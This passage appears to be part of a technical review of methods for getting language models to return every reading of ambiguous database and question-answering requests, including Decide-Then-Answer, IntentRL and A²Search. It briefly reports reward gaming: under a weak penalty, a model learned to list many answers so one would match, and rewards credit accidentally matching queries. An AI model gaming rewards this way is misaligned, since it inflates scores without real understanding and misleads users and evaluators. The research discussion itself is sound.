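These scores don't penalise extra queries. In a later test, Saparina and Lapata found that a version trained on AMBROSIA had a recall of 59.7% but a precision of 26.3% on that dataset. It wrote roughly five queries per question, of which one or two were right. The researchers argue that users can ignore irrelevant readings, but a user who can't read SQL would have trouble spotting a query that doesn't match its description.

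### Deciding whether a choice is open

Xu and colleagues tried to avoid these extra answers with a method called Decide-Then-Answer:

1. One call to the model lists the readings of the request, each written as a complete request.
2. If there is only one reading, a second call answers it. If there are more, up to four readings each get their own call.
3. A program runs the queries, drops any that fail and merges identical results.
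4. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

The researchers developed the method on 60 AMBROSIA questions. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on 90 ambiguous and 60 clear AMBROSIA questions they hadn't used before, and on 111 of their own request sets. The figures below combine the results from both models. "All" is the share of ambiguous or open requests for which a method returned every reading.

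| | AMBROSIA: all | Precision, clear | Request sets: all | Precision, specific | Calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 9% | 65% | 0% | 91% | 1 |
| Prompt asking for all readings | 24% | 55% | 50% | 89% | 1 |
| Same prompt, three runs | 31% | 54% | 59% | 87% | 3 |
| Readings listed first | 47% | 45% | 20% | 43% | 5–8 |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 38% | 65% | 63% | 95% | about 3 |

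Xu and colleagues emphasise their method's gains over a single-answer baseline, which are 29 points on AMBROSIA and 63 on the request sets. They chose this baseline because commercial database assistants give one answer, but a single query can't return two different results. The baseline presumably scored above zero on AMBROSIA because the scoring was sometimes lenient.

Decide-Then-Answer raises recall by about 14 and 13 points over the prompt that asks for all readings, which is a harder baseline to beat. Running that prompt three times takes about as many calls as Decide-Then-Answer and comes within 8 points of its recall on AMBROSIA and 4 on the request sets. Decide-Then-Answer has a clearer advantage in precision, which was about 11 points higher on AMBROSIA than with three runs. Its first step found no open choice in 86% to 90% of the specific requests, so it gave those only one answer.

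The first step can also leave out readings that the model could have found. With GPT-6 Sol, Decide-Then-Answer covered every reading for 37 of the 90 ambiguous questions, compared with 54 for the older method, which starts by listing the readings. With Sonnet, the two methods did about equally well.

On the request sets, the older method did badly because its short restatements left out other requirements. Xu and colleagues tested this by varying how they told models which reading the user wanted. When they kept the open request and added one clause stating the choice, the models wrote the right query 80.7% of the time, about as often as for the original specific requests. When a model rewrote the request to include the choice, accuracy fell by 8.5 to 10.5 points. The rewrite usually kept the choice but dropped another detail, such as a formula or an output column. So listing readings can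 lower recall even when the listed readings are correct.

### Fewer turns than a question

The researchers also simulated users who had one reading in mind. If the first response didn't include that reading, the user stated it and the model answered again. On AMBROSIA, with one in five requests ambiguous, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35.0 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question, and 14.9 fewer than giving a single answer. On the request sets, it needed 40.8 and 22.1 fewer. Its final answer was also correct more often, by 3 to 13 points.

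The saving of 35.0 turns is surprisingly large, because only 20 of every 100 requests were ambiguous, and asking about only those would add just 20 turns. In this test, the system asked whenever the first step of Decide-Then-Answer found an open choice, so it must have asked about at least 15 clear requests per 100. With a better judge of ambiguity, clarifying questions would add fewer turns.

Counting turns also leaves out the time users spend comparing several answers. The simulated user always recognised the right reading, but a real analyst might not. Still, a user can ignore a mistaken alternative but has to answer a mistaken question before getting any result.

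### Training a model to list readings

In fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example outputs. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own outputs and learns from the rewards they get. Saparina and Lapata tried both on Qwen3 4B Instruct. Their reinforcement learning method, IntentRL, has five steps:

1. The model analyses a question and lists up to five readings, each with its answer.
2. It does this 16 times for each training question.
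3. A program matches the listed answers one-to-one with the recorded ones, ignoring how the model worded the readings.
4. If the question has several recorded answers, the reward is recall. If it has one, the reward is precision.
5. Training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The method needs only recorded answers, so nobody has to write out readings or clarifying questions.

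The effect of an output on the model depends on how its reward $R_i$ compares with the average $\bar{R}$ for the same question, measured in standard deviations $\sigma_R$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Suppose there are four attempts instead of 16, and three find one of two readings while the fourth finds both. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the fourth attempt gets an $A$ of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6. If every attempt finds only one reading, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

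This reward does not penalize the model for listing wrong answers to an ambiguous question. But the model isn't told how many answers the dataset records for each question, so it risks a penalty whenever it lists several. The researchers repeated the ambiguous questions in the training data until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one.

They trained one model on AMBROSIA and another on Abg-CoQA, and tested the first on AmbiQT without further training. "Precision" is for clear questions.

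| | AMBROSIA: recall | Full coverage | Precision | Abg-CoQA: recall | Full coverage | Precision | AmbiQT: full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, prompted | 22.5 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 62.3 | 45.5 | 40.6 | 9.3 |
| 235B, prompted | 46.2 | 18.3 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 45.5 | 42.1 | 38.2 |
| 4B, fine-tuned | 68.5 | 58.8 | 74.7 | 48.1 | 20.3 | 70.6 | 9.1 |
| 4B, IntentRL | 82.4 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 61.0 | 40.7 | 49.1 |

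On AMBROSIA, the small model trained with IntentRL did far better than a prompted model almost 60 times its size. After the same training, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B reached similar full coverage, at 69.5% and 71.8%.

Fine-tuning lowered recall on Abg-CoQA from 62.3% to 48.1%. Saparina and Lapata think the model overfitted to the clear questions and learned to give one answer. Another likely cause is that the fine-tuned model no longer analysed the question first, because the dataset has no written analyses to learn from. Before fine-tuning, the model's recall without an analysis was only 41.5%, so fine-tuning may have slightly improved recall when the model answers without one.

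IntentRL had the best recall on Abg-CoQA, but its precision on clear questions was 40.7%, almost the same as before training. The model gave about two answers to a typical question that had one recorded answer.

### Whether training adds the ability

Saparina and Lapata conclude from the rise in full coverage on AMBROSIA, from 3.8% to 74.1%, that a model can learn to reason about ambiguity even when it largely lacks the ability at first. But the 3.8% is weak evidence that the ability was lacking. With the same prompt, the untrained model answered only 22.0% of the clear questions correctly, so it would have failed on most ambiguous ones even if it had considered every reading.

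AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions have two or three readings, with an average of 2.3. If a model considered every reading and wrote each query correctly with probability $p$, its full coverage would be about

$$0.7p^2 + 0.3p^3$$

The table uses each model's accuracy on clear questions as a rough estimate of $p$. For the untrained 4B model, it uses results from the prompt that asks only for queries, which gave much better SQL.

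| | Right on clear questions | Expected full coverage | Actual full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, prompted | 58.3 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 235B, prompted | 74.1 | 51 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 82.2 | 64 | 16.0 |
| 4B, fine-tuned | 77.7 | 56 | 58.8 |
| 4B, IntentRL | 88.7 | 76 | 74.1 |

The prompted models covered far fewer questions than their SQL skills would allow, while both trained models covered about as many as expected. Training therefore improved the small model's SQL and nearly eliminated collapse on this dataset. The calculation assumes that errors on different readings are independent, but only very strong dependence could explain gaps this large.

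The table doesn't show whether the untrained models could have found the missing readings themselves. The training method suggests they sometimes could, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs the model already produces. If every attempt had a 3.8% chance of covering all the readings, about 46% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, which is enough for training to make full coverage common.

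Changing the mix of training questions had a large effect. When Saparina and Lapata trained a model on AMBROSIA without repeating the ambiguous questions, it got 84.5% of the clear questions right but covered every reading of only 9.2% of the ambiguous ones. On Abg-CoQA, full coverage rose from 15.5% with the original mix to 59.4% when the researchers removed clear questions until ambiguous ones outnumbered them three to one. This added no ambiguous questions, so the model probably learned mainly when to give several answers. Some of the readings may still have been new to it, but it seems to have already had much of the ability to produce them.

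### The price of an extra answer

Other researchers penalise extra answers directly. In *A²Search*, the reward for a list with at least one correct answer is

$$R = 1 - \alpha(1 - \text{F1})$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how heavily the reward penalizes an imperfect list. Suppose a model lists five answers, one of them correct, to a question with one valid answer. Precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33, so the reward is 0.47 with an $\alpha$ of 0.8, 0.73 with 0.4 and 0.93 with 0.1. When the penalty was weak, the model quickly learned to list many answers so that at least one would match. With an $\alpha$ of 0.4, it learned to list a moderate number.

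*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) uses a similar reward to train a model to ask questions. For an ambiguous request, the reward is the F1 score of the model's questions against the request's recorded ambiguities. For a clear request, the reward is 1 if the model asks nothing and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues propose using their request sets for a training reward too. The model would get credit on an open request only if it returned both readings, and would be penalized for returning any alternative on a specific request.

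Training for several answers can also make a model's first answer less accurate. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trained models to produce sets of answers to medical and general questions. The sets included correct alternatives that models with ordinary training had missed, but models trained to give one answer were more accurate on their top choice.

### Readings or the dataset's habits

A model can score well on a dataset by learning its patterns, such as which parts of a question tend to be ambiguous and which columns the recorded queries return. Fine-tuning seems to teach many of these patterns. After fine-tuning on AmbiQT-style questions, Llama 3.1 8B found all the queries for 63.2% of AmbiQT's questions but only 0.4% of AMBROSIA's. After fine-tuning on AMBROSIA, it found all the queries for 66.4% of AMBROSIA's questions and 10.2% of AmbiQT's.

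Even after training on AMBROSIA, the two-stage method covered only 30.5% of the dataset's questions. Saparina and Lapata inspected its output and found that some readings were correct, but the code model, which hadn't been trained on AMBROSIA, wrote the wrong queries for them. They suspect that it didn't know the dataset's conventions for writing queries. If so, some of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from learning those conventions.

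When trained on AMBROSIA and tested on AmbiQT, IntentRL covered 49.1% of the questions, compared with 9.1% for fine-tuning and 38.2% for the prompted 235B model. Saparina and Lapata conclude that IntentRL learned general reasoning about ambiguity.

The evidence supports a narrower claim because both datasets are about databases and contain questions in which a word fits more than one column or table. Every AmbiQT question in the test has two recorded queries, so a model that habitually looked for a second column would score higher. Results on clear AmbiQT questions would have revealed this habit, but Saparina and Lapata report none. They also didn't test whether a model trained on database questions finds more readings in conversations.

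The model earns the same reward whether it understood a reading or wrote a query that happens to match it. For example, the printed output for the request about horror films and thrillers, apparently from the trained model, would earn full recall even though it matched the second reading only because it left out brackets.

Human judges found the model's reading compatible with its paired answer in 90.0% of the pairs from Abg-CoQA and 91.7% of those from AMBROSIA. But a paraphrase of the original question is compatible with any of its answers, so this check doesn't show that the readings differ. The researchers found some such paraphrases among the AMBROSIA readings.

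### When the facts are missing

Training a model to look for readings can't supply facts it lacks. Saparina and Lapata also tested IntentRL on AmbigQA without giving the model access to Wikipedia. F1 on the ambiguous questions rose from 6.3 with prompting to 13.6, slightly above the 11.2 from fine-tuning. All three scores are very low, probably because a model this small hasn't learned most of the answers.

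Searching for better evidence can raise recall. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2023), in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, had a model write 127 million specific questions and their answers from Wikipedia passages. Given an ambiguous question such as "Where is the home stadium of the Michigan Wolverines?", their system looks for similar questions in the database and retrieves the passages they came from. The aim is to find passages about both the football and the basketball team.

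On AmbigQA questions with several answers, ten passages found in this way contained 63.4% of the recorded answers, compared with 61.9% for an ordinary search. The gain was larger on another set of web questions, where the share rose from 46.3% to 53.0%.

On ASQA, a T5 model left out many of the recorded answers that were in its input, and adding more evidence barely changed how many it included. Five passages contained about 66% of the answers, but the paragraph the model wrote from them included only 40%. Doubling the number of passages lowered that to 39%. When Sun and colleagues instead added ten of the specific questions and their answers to the five passages, the share of answers in the input rose to 71%, but the share in the paragraph rose only to 42%.
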